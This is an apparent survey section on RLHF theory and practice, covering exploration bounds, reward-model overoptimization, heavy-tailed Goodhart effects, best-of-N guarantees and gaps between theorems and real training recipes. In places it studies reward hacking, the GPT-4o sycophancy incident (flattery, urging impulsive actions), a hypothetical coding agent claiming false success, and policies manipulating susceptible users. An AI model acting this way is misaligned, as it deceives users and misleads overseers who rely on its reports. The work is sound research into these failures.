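Sample complexity is the number of judgments a learner needs. Foster and colleagues separately count the responses it must generate, most of which nobody has to judge. In their framework, the learner can discover responses only by sampling from the reference policy or from a policy that reweights it using d features. They measure coverage by C, the largest ratio of a response's probability under the optimal policy to its probability under the reference policy.

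Exploration bonuses had already shown that the number of labels need not depend on C. With XPO, the bound for linear features is about d²/ε². Foster and colleagues prove that the amount of generation does depend on C. Their hard case has one prompt and one hidden good response that the reference policy almost never gives. The learner can sample from the reference policy until the response appears, which takes about C attempts. Alternatively, it can try other parameter settings. But the response becomes likely only if the parameters point almost exactly in the right direction, and the number of directions to try grows exponentially with d. Unless the learner gets labels for at least an eighth of all possible responses, it has to generate a number of responses of order at least

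min( C, e^(1/(2β)), e^(β²d/2) ).

The last two terms limit how many samples the theorem can show a real model needs. With 4,096 features, the smaller of the two terms peaks at e⁸, or about 3,000, when β = 1/16 and the terms are equal. With 12,288 features, the peak is about 100,000. Apart from a constant factor, the theorem can't show that a model with that many features needs more samples than this, however bad its coverage, though it may need far more. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* adds that bounds of this kind describe how long it takes to get the first good response, not how fast the error falls afterwards.

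Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, for which the number of responses generated grows only polynomially with C. It first draws many pairs of responses from the reference policy. It requests labels for a pair only if the difference in features points in a direction that earlier pairs have not covered well. Only a limited number of pairs can pass this test in d dimensions, so drawing more candidates takes more computation but requires few extra labels.

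In the second phase, the algorithm samples from a Gibbs policy for its current reward estimate, but treats the estimated reward gap as zero wherever the features are still too uncertain. This keeps the policy from favoring responses whose rewards are poorly measured. Up to logarithmic factors, the algorithm needs about R_max²·d²/(β·min(ε, β)) labels, and the number of responses it must generate is the square of that number times C·R_max²/β². For ten features, R_max = 1 and β = ε = 0.1, this comes to 10,000 labels and 10¹⁰·C responses. The algorithm is therefore important mainly as proof that polynomial numbers of labels and responses are enough.

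Changing only the training loss can't achieve this in general. Methods such as XPO draw every response from a trained policy, and choosing the right policy can be as hard as satisfying as many clauses as possible in a logical formula. Foster and colleagues prove that no method of this kind can be efficient in both labels and computation, assuming a standard conjecture about the difficulty of such problems. Their proof doesn't apply to SpannerSampling because it filters responses after sampling them. The hardness result and SpannerSampling's guarantee both concern policies that are linear in fixed features, and Foster and colleagues leave general neural networks as an open problem.

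Exploring one token at a time can reduce the computation further. If the optimal policy at most doubles the reference probability of each token, the probability ratio for a 100-token response can reach 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Foster and colleagues' multi-turn algorithm depends on the ratio for a single token, here 2. It works backwards from the last token, fitting a policy for each position and collecting partial responses that help to estimate that policy.

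This requires the optimal token probabilities to have the assumed linear form, which linear rewards do not guarantee. Foster and colleagues describe the result as a proof of concept. The algorithm also applies to other sequential tasks if the learner can return to earlier states. This is easy when generating text and often possible when using a tool in a sandbox, but impossible in a conversation with a human user.

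### Whether training goes beyond the base model

Coverage has a simple meaning when a program checks the answers. Suppose the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) answers a question correctly with probability p. A policy that gives only the base model's correct answers, in the same proportions, makes each of them 1/p times as likely, so C = 1/p. A model that answers correctly once in a million tries will almost never receive a reward to learn from.

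*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether training with verifiable rewards enables a model to solve questions that its base model can't. It measures *pass@k*, the share of questions for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A question that a model answers correctly 1% of the time has a 92% chance of counting as solved at k = 256. Pass@k for large k can therefore fall while average accuracy, or pass@1, rises. If training turned a 1% success rate on every question into 100% on half of them and 0% on the rest, pass@1 would rise from 1% to 50%, and pass@256 would fall from 92% to 50%.

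They found a milder version of this pattern. In one experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on 2,000 competition problems, using GRPO without a KL penalty. The table gives percentages for the training problems and for 821 similar test problems.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training | Pass@256, training | Pass@1, test | Pass@256, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
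| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Publicly available models showed the same trade-off on mathematics and programming, as did a model that Yue and colleagues trained themselves for visual reasoning. On Minerva, a set of science and math questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at k = 128. On the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 competition, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once, including all 19 that its trained version solved. Among about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved one that its starting model did not, and failed four that its starting model solved.

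Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's results. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. To check, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable questions. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such questions on GSM8K, and for 5 of 6 on AIME after they removed problems that were easy to guess. The programming results are also hard to explain by guessing, since a program must pass all its tests.

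Base models do not always overtake trained ones at large k, however. When Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms, PPO and RLOO each reached a pass@256 of 69.2% on the test problems and Reinforce++ reached 69.7%, compared with 69.1% for the base model. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, all six scored between 96.4% and 97.4%, compared with 96.2% for the base model. These differences are small enough to be noise. Together with the table, they suggest that pass@256 changes little at first and declines if training continues.

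Exact optimization would raise pass@k for every k instead of causing this decline. With rewards of 0 and 1, the Gibbs policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β) on every question. At β = 0.1, a success rate of one in a million would become about 2%, and the chance of solving that question in 256 tries would rise from 0.03% to more than 99%. Actual training can reinforce only the correct answers it samples. Yue and colleagues suggest that responses far from the base model's usual ones are mostly invalid, so training pushes the policy back towards the responses it already tends to give.

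Reduced randomness explains only part of the effect. Pass@k improved slightly when the trained model's sampling temperature was high enough to make its answers as varied as the base model's, but the base model still led. Sampling 32 answers per question during training instead of 8 also helped a little. A small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but greatly lowered pass@128, even though the penalty is supposed to keep the policy close to the base model.

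*Distillation*, which trains a model to imitate a stronger model's solutions, gave a different result. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had a consistently higher pass@k than its base model. This fits the theory of Foster and colleagues, whose lower bound applies to learners that must find every response by sampling from their own policies, whereas a teacher can supply a solution that the student would almost never produce.

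These experiments used open models of up to 32 billion parameters, and the controlled runs were short. Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model trained for much longer could overtake the base model, and they suggest better exploration and multi-turn interaction as possible ways past the limit. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training can get past the limit with a curriculum, which presents easier tasks before harder ones so that the model has some success to learn from at each stage.

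The sampling argument does not rule this out. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time, so it solves the problem once in ten billion attempts. If training supplies the first nine steps, one attempt in ten succeeds. Once the model has learned the last step, training can withhold the ninth as well, and so on back to the beginning. Amani and co-authors proposed a method in 2025 that adaptively reveals parts of worked solutions. But the revealed steps bring in information from outside the model, much as distillation does. A curriculum of easier problems without hints relies instead on skills transferring between problems, which the single-prompt lower bound of Foster and colleagues does not cover.

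## When the measured reward differs from what people want

More samples and longer training make a policy better at earning the measured reward. This reward is only a *proxy* for what people want, whether it comes from a reward model, a rating button or a program. More data will bring the two together if they differ because labels are noisy or scarce, but not if the labels are consistently biased in one direction.

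### Random noise and systematic bias

Suppose judges comparing y1 with y2, the better response, click the wrong button 20% of the time. Then y2 wins 64% of comparisons instead of 73%. The fitted reward gap shrinks from 1 to 0.57, but y2 still ranks first, and additional labels make that ranking more certain.

Now suppose the judges never misclick, but y1 is much longer and they judge it as if its length added 1.5 to its reward. Then y2 wins only 38% of comparisons. After ten comparisons, there is a 13% chance that y2 has won more often than it has lost. After 100, the chance is below 1%, so additional labels make the wrong ranking more likely.

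Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, prove a limit on what any algorithm can achieve with such labels. In each of K episodes, the learner runs a policy, and M sources compare the result with one from a reference policy. The sources can be annotators, experts or reward models. Each has some probability of preferring the learner's result, which may differ from the probability under the ideal judgment. For every source, these differences add up to at most ω over the K episodes. Regret is the total shortfall in the ideal probability of beating the reference policy, and on some problems every algorithm has regret of at least order

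max( √(K/M), ω ),

up to logarithms.

The first term comes from random noise. After K episodes the learner has KM labels from M sources, so its estimates have errors of order 1/√(KM), which add up to regret of about √(K/M) over K episodes. Using a hundred sources instead of one reduces this term by a factor of ten, but adding sources does not reduce the second term.

To see why, suppose one of two policies beats the reference policy 55% of the time and the other 50%, but the biased labels favor each over the reference 50% of the time. The labels then don't show which policy is better. Each label's probability is off by at most 0.05, so this can continue for ω/0.05 episodes before the total error exceeds ω. For any learner, there is a version of the problem in which it picks the worse policy in at least half of those episodes. It loses 0.05 each time, for a total loss of at least ω/2.

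If the average error per episode stays constant, ω grows in proportion to K, and so does regret. With K = 10,000 episodes, M = 100 sources and an average error of 0.05, √(K/M) is 10 but ω is 500.

The bound describes the worst case for a bias of a given size. The 20% misclick rate lowers y2's win rate by 9 percentage points in every comparison, which also makes ω large but does not change the ranking. Shi and colleagues measure every source against a single ideal judgment, so legitimate disagreement among annotators counts as error in their ω.

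The paper gives an algorithm whose regret is of order √(K/M) + ω when the environment's transitions are known, leaving out factors that do not involve K, M or ω. The algorithm gives less weight to comparisons about which its estimates are uncertain, so a biased label can't move a poorly measured estimate far. An optimistic algorithm that pools all the labels and treats them as unbiased can have much larger regret, of order min(ω√K, K). For K = 10,000 and ω = 50, that is 5,000, or half the largest possible regret. The bias distorts this algorithm's estimate, and its margin of error is too narrow to include the true value. Because the algorithm is optimistic, it then repeatedly selects the policies that the bias favors.

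### Overoptimization curves

Even with unbiased labels, a reward model makes errors that training can exploit. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the damage grows as a policy moves away from its starting point. This would have taken too many human judgments, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the true, or *gold*, reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels and kept the rest for testing. Then they optimized GPT-3 policies against the proxies, using either best-of-N sampling or PPO without a KL penalty.

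The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score was close to

d·(a − b·d) for best-of-N, and d·(a − b·log d) for PPO,

where a and b are positive constants that depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000.

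For best-of-N sampling, the formula peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The divergence for best-of-N is about log N − (N−1)/N. If the gold score peaked at N = 19, where the divergence is 2, the gain would disappear at about N = 8,100, where the divergence is 8. With PPO, the gain reaches zero at e² ≈ 7.4 times the divergence at the peak.

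PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, so knowing what divergence is safe for one method doesn't help much in choosing a safe one for the other. Larger proxies and more training data led to higher gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

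In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but not the gold score, so its effect was like stopping training early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to PPO's settings.

The fall in the gold score implies that the proxy's errors either are not normally distributed or depend on the gold reward. If the proxy equaled the gold reward plus independent normal noise, selecting for a high proxy score would always raise the expected gold score. With equal variances for the noise and the gold reward, the expected gold score would rise by half a point for each point gained on the proxy. Such noise can explain disappointing gains, but not a decline.

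Methods without a separate reward model show the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the PPO formula to DPO-type methods, using GPT-4 win rates instead of the gold score. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well as the formula, so the logarithm may not be essential. Correcting the objective for response length did not prevent overoptimization.

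### How much more data helps

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of dataset size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution. Measured in standard deviations of that distribution, the gain from n comparisons and a KL divergence of at most D is never more than

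√( 2·min( D, log(1 + 2pn) ) ),

where p is the fraction of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because n comparisons involve at most 2n responses, and the highest of m normal draws is typically about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the mean. Noisy labels obey the same upper limit.

At p = 1 and with no limit on D, the largest possible gain is 3.9 standard deviations for 1,000 comparisons and 5.4 for a million, so a thousand times more comparisons raises it by only 38%. The formula also suggests letting the permitted divergence grow like log(pn), because a smaller limit leaves possible gains unused and a larger one risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

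To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They evaluated each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses per prompt, recording the highest gold score that best-of-N reached at any N. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log n) explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 80.3% for √n. A line in log n explained almost as much, 99.0%, but tests on the two larger proxies favored √(log n).

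In one set of runs, Aouad and colleagues added random noise by drawing the labels from Bradley–Terry probabilities, which reversed 33.6% of them, and growth still roughly followed √(log n). However, finding each peak required the gold scores, which a developer does not have. The experiments also selected or reweighted existing samples and did not train a policy.

Both this study and that of Gao and colleagues define the gold model's judgments as correct. They therefore measure errors from limited data and limited proxies, but not bias in human labels, which would add another gap between the proxy and what people want.

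### Heavy-tailed error

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the KL penalty can fail completely as a safeguard when the proxy sometimes makes enormous errors. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.)

The proxy reward is the true reward plus an error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of a value above t falls more slowly than every exponential e^(−at) with a > 0. Power laws are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

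The proof constructs a policy that exploits the tail. Let q be the probability that a response from the reference policy has a proxy reward above t. The new policy gives such responses with total probability c/t and otherwise behaves like the reference policy. Each of them earns more than t, so for large t they raise the average proxy reward by at least about c. The KL divergence is approximately

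(c/t) · log( (c/t)/q ) ≤ (c/t) · log(1/q), for t > c.

With a heavy tail, log(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as t increases. The gain stays at c, which can be as large as we like.

The table shows the divergence for c = 10 when the proxy reward's reference distribution is a power law, with q = 1/t³, and when it is exponential, with q = e^(−t).

| Threshold t | Probability of a response above t | KL, power law | KL, exponential |
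|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

The average proxy reward rises by about 15 under the power law and about 10 under the exponential distribution. Under the exponential distribution, a gain of 10 requires a divergence of at least 7.6.

A light-tailed true reward barely changes. If it is normal with a standard deviation of 1, a policy with divergence D can raise its average by at most √(2D), which is 0.024 in the last row of the table. As the divergence approaches zero, any gain in true reward disappears, while the proxy reward can grow without limit.

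For a heavy-tailed proxy, the Gibbs policy does not exist, because its normalizing constant Z, the reference policy's average of e^(r/β), is infinite for every β. The penalized objective then has no maximum, however strong the penalty.

The theorem proves that bad policies with high scores exist, but it doesn't prove that training finds them. Training can exploit an extreme error only after sampling a response that contains one, and in the last row of the table such a response occurs once in 10¹⁸ samples from the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues think that in practice the reward and the divergence are more likely to both grow large, in which case the true reward may still improve. A bounded or light-tailed reward rules out the construction.

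Light tails are not enough to guarantee a good outcome, however. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error and the true reward are light-tailed and independent, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the average true reward without limit. Independence is essential to this result. They give a counterexample in which the true reward V is normal with variance 1. The error is normal with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. It averages zero at every value of V. But responses with very high proxy scores almost always come from the middle range, where large errors occur, so their average true reward never grows large. (Kwa and colleagues state that it approaches 0. A direct calculation gives 1, because a slightly higher V makes a high total more likely, but the gain is limited either way.)

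### The tails of actual reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. The smaller model's scores on 30,000 random token sequences were approximately normal. Starling's scores on 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were also approximately normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, but a chat model is a more realistic starting policy than random tokens.

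They also searched for high-scoring texts with an algorithm designed to find adversarial inputs. The best text it found scored only about 2.2 and had a probability of about e^(−1340) under the chat model. Outputting that text 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 from the chat model and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

These results are reassuring about ordinary sampling from the two models. But 16,000 samples contain little information about responses that occur less than once in 16,000 samples, and training can make much rarer responses common. The tests also measured the tail of the total reward rather than the tail of the error, though the error is unlikely to be heavy-tailed if the total is light-tailed.

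Light-tailed error that is independent of the true reward should not make the true reward fall, so light tails make the results of Gao and colleagues harder to explain. Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason is that the error and the true reward are dependent. Responses that exploit flaws in the reward model may also be worse for the reader. For example, if the reward model favors length, padding may displace useful content. Kwa and colleagues also acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

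### Guarantees for best-of-N

Best-of-N sampling is the simplest way to use a proxy reward, and it has precise guarantees. Suppose the fitted rewards for y1 to y4 are 0, 1, 2 and 3, as in the earlier example, where the rare response y4 has a true reward of 0 but won a comparison by luck. The average true reward is 0.50 with one sample and rises to 1.91 at N = 40, where most batches contain y3 but few contain y4. It falls to 0.74 at N = 1,000, where about 63% of batches contain y4, and to 0.01 at N = 5,000.

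Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that this pattern is general. Let s² be the proxy's mean squared error on responses from the reference policy, R_max the range of rewards and C the average probability ratio that measured coverage for fixed datasets. If N is at least of order C·log(R_max/s), best-of-N falls short of the target policy by at most the order of

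R_max · C · log(R_max/s) / N + s·√N.

The first term reflects the chance that no sample is as good as a response from the target policy, and it shrinks as N grows. The second reflects errors in the proxy. Best-of-N can't make any response more than N times as likely as it was under the reference policy, so its coverage value is at most N. The Cauchy–Schwarz argument used for trained policies then shows that the proxy's average error on the selected responses is at most s√N.

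If R_max = 1, C = 10 and s = 0.01, then ignoring constants and logarithms, both terms equal 0.1 at N = 100. At N = 10,000, the second term reaches 1, which equals R_max, so the bound guarantees nothing. Even with the best N, the bound shrinks only in proportion to s^(2/3), and Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N can't do better in general.

Best-of-N does better if the largest probability ratio is also moderate. When answers are either right or wrong, the ideal policy's largest ratio equals its average ratio, so best-of-N with a well-chosen N is close to the best possible method.

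Huang and colleagues' alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, applies the χ² penalty from χPO without training a new policy. It draws N responses and gives each one the weight

max( 0, (r̂(x, y) − λ)/β ),

where r̂ is the proxy reward, and it chooses λ so that the weights average 1. It then accepts responses at random, with probabilities proportional to their weights. With β = 0.1, large N and the fitted rewards above, the method returns y4 about 2% of the time, and the average true reward is 1.96.

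For the best β, its shortfall is at most of order s√C, which is 0.03 in the numerical example. No algorithm can guarantee a smaller order of error. For any fixed β, the guarantee still holds as N increases, because N now controls only the amount of computation. But the best β depends on s and C, and a developer doesn't know either value.

The experiments used math and multiple-choice questions with known answers. On GSM8K, with answers from the small Phi-3-Mini model, best-of-8,192 with a weak reward model reduced accuracy by 5.6% compared with a single sample. InferenceTimePessimism raised it by 0.9%, which is within the margin of error. With the strongest reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and InferenceTimePessimism by 12.4%. The comparison tuned β for InferenceTimePessimism but kept N fixed for best-of-N, so it does not show what best-of-N would have achieved with a well-chosen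 N.

### When the reward is approval

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows how a proxy can fail in a widely used product. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the update made the model noticeably sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

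The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI said that user feedback can favor agreeable answers, and that the update's combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, which the blogger Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

A small shift in the weights of a combined reward can have a large effect. Suppose an honest answer earns 1 on the main signal and 0 on user approval, a flattering answer earns the reverse, and the reference policy gives them equally often. At β = 0.1, the Gibbs policy favors the honest answer by 7.4 to 1 if approval has a weight of 40%. At 60%, it favors the flattering answer by the same ratio. (These numbers are illustrative, since OpenAI did not publish its weights.)

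OpenAI did not catch the problem in its tests before release. The model did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges these trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of signal it had added to the training reward. A trial with more users would have measured their approval more precisely without revealing that approval was the wrong target. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well.

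This case does not isolate the effect of user feedback, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment.

User feedback can reward worse behavior than flattery if some users are easy to manipulate and the conversation reveals who they are. Suppose manipulation earns approval from 2% of users, and the policy always answers them with a response that the reference policy gives once in 1,000 tries. The KL divergence is 6.9 on those users' prompts but only 0.14 on average across all users, so a limit on average divergence would allow this policy. The average user rating would also barely change.

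A judge who sees only part of the model's work creates a similar bias. Suppose a coding agent fails at a task and can either admit this or claim success. If judges read only the final report, they may prefer the claim of success 90% of the time. The fitted reward of the false claim is then 2.2 higher, and at β = 1 the Gibbs policy multiplies the odds of the false claim over the admission by nine. More judges reading the same report would confirm this preference, while judges who also checked the code would prefer the honest report.

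### What remedies can correct

A reward ensemble combines several reward models and scores each response by the average or the lowest of their scores. Aouad and colleagues cite evidence that ensembles reduce overoptimization. One paper they cite, by Eisenstein and co-authors (2023), is subtitled "Reward model ensembles mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

Ensembles work when their members make different errors. Suppose five reward models each train on a random resample of the same comparisons, drawn with replacement. The single comparison that y4 won is missing from about 37% of such resamples, so there is a 90% chance that at least one of the five models trains without it. That model's training data gives no reason to rate y4 highly, and taking the lowest of the five scores removes most of y4's advantage. But if judges favor long answers, every resample reflects that preference.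 The five models then agree on the wrong score, which makes it look certain.

Limiting the range of the reward reduces the effect of extreme errors. If the developer caps y4's fitted reward at 2, the Gibbs policy at β = 0.1 produces y4 about 1% of the time instead of almost always. But the cap has to be close to the true maximum, and Kwa and colleagues warn that capping can distort the goal. A stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to limit the size of a very large loss.

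New labels on the current policy's responses correct errors caused by poor coverage, including the overrating of responses that optimization has made common. The slow growth that Aouad and colleagues found does not rule out larger gains from such labels, because they assume in their theory that developers choose the pairs in advance and leave adaptive collection to future work.

Fresh labels from the same judges under the same conditions repeat any bias those judges have. To correct it, developers need a different kind of measurement, such as experts with more time, access to the agent's full record, or a test for a specific suspected flaw. A test of this last kind may need only a few hundred judgments. With 400 pairs of equally good answers that differ in length, the share of judgments favoring the longer one has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, so a share of 55% would be two standard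 errors above the 50% expected without length bias. But developers have to suspect a particular bias before they can test for it, and even then they may not do so. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and block releases over behavioral problems even when user trials look good. These measures address bias in the reward more directly than an ensemble or a stronger KL penalty, because they do not rely on the reward that the policy has learned to maximize. But if developers repeatedly adjust training until the model does well on a sycophancy test, the test becomes another proxy that they are optimizing, and its errors can affect the model's behavior.

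## How the theorems' assumptions compare with actual training

Few developers publish enough about their training to show how closely it matches the theorems' assumptions. One exception is the research institute Ai2, which released the training data, code, intermediate checkpoints and logs for its Olmo 3 family of language models (Interconnects, *Olmo 3*).

### The Olmo 3 recipe

The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) describes three training stages that followed pretraining for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Ai2 first fine-tuned the model on worked solutions that other models had written, then applied DPO, then used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The last stage used an extension of GRPO and ran for 750 steps. Ai2 later continued the run to 2,300 steps and released the result as Olmo 3.1.

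The DPO stage used about 200,000 pairs of answers, according to the online notes *OLMo 3 Think*, and Ai2 built them by *delta learning*. In the basic version of this method, illustrated in the RLHF Book's *from research to practice*, the preferred answer comes from a small model and the rejected one from an even smaller model, and nobody compares the two. In Ai2's earlier Tülu 3 recipe, a pool of 22 models wrote the answers and GPT-4o judged them.

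*WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, trained 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models on different public datasets, which Ai2 made for its Instruct models rather than its reasoning models. Its DPO run made one pass over the data with β = 5. Its GRPO run took 450 steps with eight answers per prompt, four minibatches per update, and clipping limits of 0.2 below and 0.272 above. A published β can't always be used directly in a bound, because some versions of DPO average log-ratios over tokens, which makes β = 5 act like 0.005 on a 1,000-token answer. For reinforcement learning, Ai2's current training code has a fixed KL weight of 0.05, according to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, though users can change it for any run.

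Olmo 3's reinforcement learning relied on verifiable rewards. *Rufus-Air*, a 2026 recipe from Amazon, trains a 106-billion-parameter model with supervised fine-tuning and then seven stages of reinforcement learning. Only the last stage uses a preference reward model, and the recipe includes no new human annotation.

*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) contains a theorem with typical assumptions. In each round, its algorithm compares a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy. It then refits the reward to all the labels so far, adds an exploration bonus, and switches to the exact optimal policy for the resulting reward. Over T rounds, its regret grows like log T under the KL penalty and several others. The table compares the assumptions of this and similar theorems with actual training.

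| Assumption | Actual training | Effect on the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts are independent draws from those users will send | Developers choose the prompts; *Rufus-Air* drops those the policy always solves and, in most stages, those it never solves | Covers only the selected prompts |
| Judges follow the Bradley–Terry model | Delta learning prefers the larger model's answer | Labels do not measure human reward gaps |
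| The reward class contains the true reward | Nobody can verify this for human preferences | Regret may grow in proportion to T |
| The learner refits exactly to all labels each round | Gradient steps on small batches | Older labels may lose influence |
| The policy is the exact optimum for the fitted reward | A limited number of gradient steps | Each round can lose more |
| The KL penalty is exact, with one β and one reference policy | Developers estimate it from samples, and some clip or drop it | Logarithmic bounds may not apply |
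| Each round brings a new judgment | No new human judgments in *Rufus-Air* | Bounds on judgments do not describe the run |
| Samples come from the current policy | Several minibatches reuse one batch of samples | Gradients can be biased |

Some newer recipes fit the table even less well. According to the RLHF Book's *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, DeepSeek built V4 (April 2026) by training more than ten domain experts and then applying multi-teacher on-policy distillation, in which a student model learns from those experts on answers it generated itself. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a fully open recipe that also ends with this kind of distillation. In both recipes, the last step uses teacher models instead of a reward learned from comparisons.

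### Approximate fits

Developers train reward models with gradient steps on small batches of comparisons and do not solve for the exact maximum likelihood estimate. The proofs need only a fit whose loss on the data is no higher than the true reward's. A large network can meet this condition by memorizing the votes, which pushes its loss close to zero. The true reward's loss is higher because it can't predict random votes, and it averages about 0.58 on comparisons of y2 with y1 in the toy example.

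The problem is more serious if each update uses only the newest labels, because the learned reward's loss on older labels may rise above the true reward's loss. If the average excess is g per label, the usual argument leaves a squared reward error of order g, which more rounds do not remove. KL-regularized regret can then grow by about g/β per round. With g = 0.001 and β = 0.01, that is 0.1 per round, ignoring constants.

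Fitting the training data exactly isn't always desirable either. In the χPO experiments, extra passes through the data made DPO's policy worse, because DPO has no pessimism to keep it from overvaluing responses that won comparisons by chance.

The policy is also approximate. Cho and Sun (2026) note in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* that exact sampling from the Gibbs policy is typically infeasible when the actions are long texts. If each round's policy falls ε short of the optimum for the fitted reward, regret eventually grows by about ε per round, even when the reward estimate is accurate.

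### When no candidate reward is correct

A similar linear term appears when the reward class doesn't contain the true reward. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, define ζ as the largest error, over all prompts and responses, of the best reward function in the class. Their optimistic algorithm has regret of order

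η · d_E · log(N·T/δ) + η · ζ² · T,

where d_E is the eluder dimension and N the number of candidate reward functions. The first term is the earlier logarithmic bound. The second adds up to ηζ² per round, however long training continues.

Suppose the reward model in the toy example must give y2 and y3 the same score. Their true rewards are 1 and 2, so the closest shared score is 1.5 and ζ = 0.5. If y1 is scored correctly, the resulting Gibbs policy falls short by 0.08 in every round at β = 1. At β = 0.1 the shortfall is 0.61, because the policy gives y2 three times as often as y3 when it should almost always give y3.

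At β = 0.1, keeping ηζ² below 0.01 requires ζ below about 0.03. This limit must hold for every possible text, so a single response that the reward model badly misjudges violates it, even if no policy would ever give that response. The actual loss depends only on errors on responses that the policies are reasonably likely to give. Hong and colleagues leave a bound in terms of those errors to future work.

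Their algorithm also requires the value of ζ to set its exploration bonus. They suggest running it with several guesses for ζ and choosing among them, which adds some regret. The theorem covers numerical rewards, not comparisons. For tasks with H steps, their misspecification term is of order ηH³ζ² per episode, so going from one step to five multiplies it by 125.

### KL penalties that are estimated, clipped or missing

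Computing the KL divergence exactly would require a sum over every possible response, so training instead averages the log-ratio ℓ = log(π/π_ref) over sampled responses. For the toy Gibbs policy at β = 1, ℓ has a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.79, and it is negative for 28% of samples. Log-ratios in language-model training can be far larger, so some developers clip them to [−τ, τ].

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the gap between a policy's measured objective and its true one. The measured objective uses the reward model, n prompts, K responses per prompt and clipped log-ratios. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most

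(1 + 2βτ) · √(log(4/δ)/2) · (1/√n + 1/√(nK)) + s·√C + β · E|ℓ − clip(ℓ)|.

The first term is sampling error. In the second term, s is the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training distribution, and C is the average probability ratio used earlier to measure coverage. The third term is the effect of clipping, which does not shrink as n and K grow.

With K = 8, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 prompts, the threshold that minimizes this bound clips about 4% of the log-ratios. For a batch of 64 prompts, the same rule would clip about half. Tang and colleagues suggest using this rule to set τ, but they report no experiment with it in the main text.

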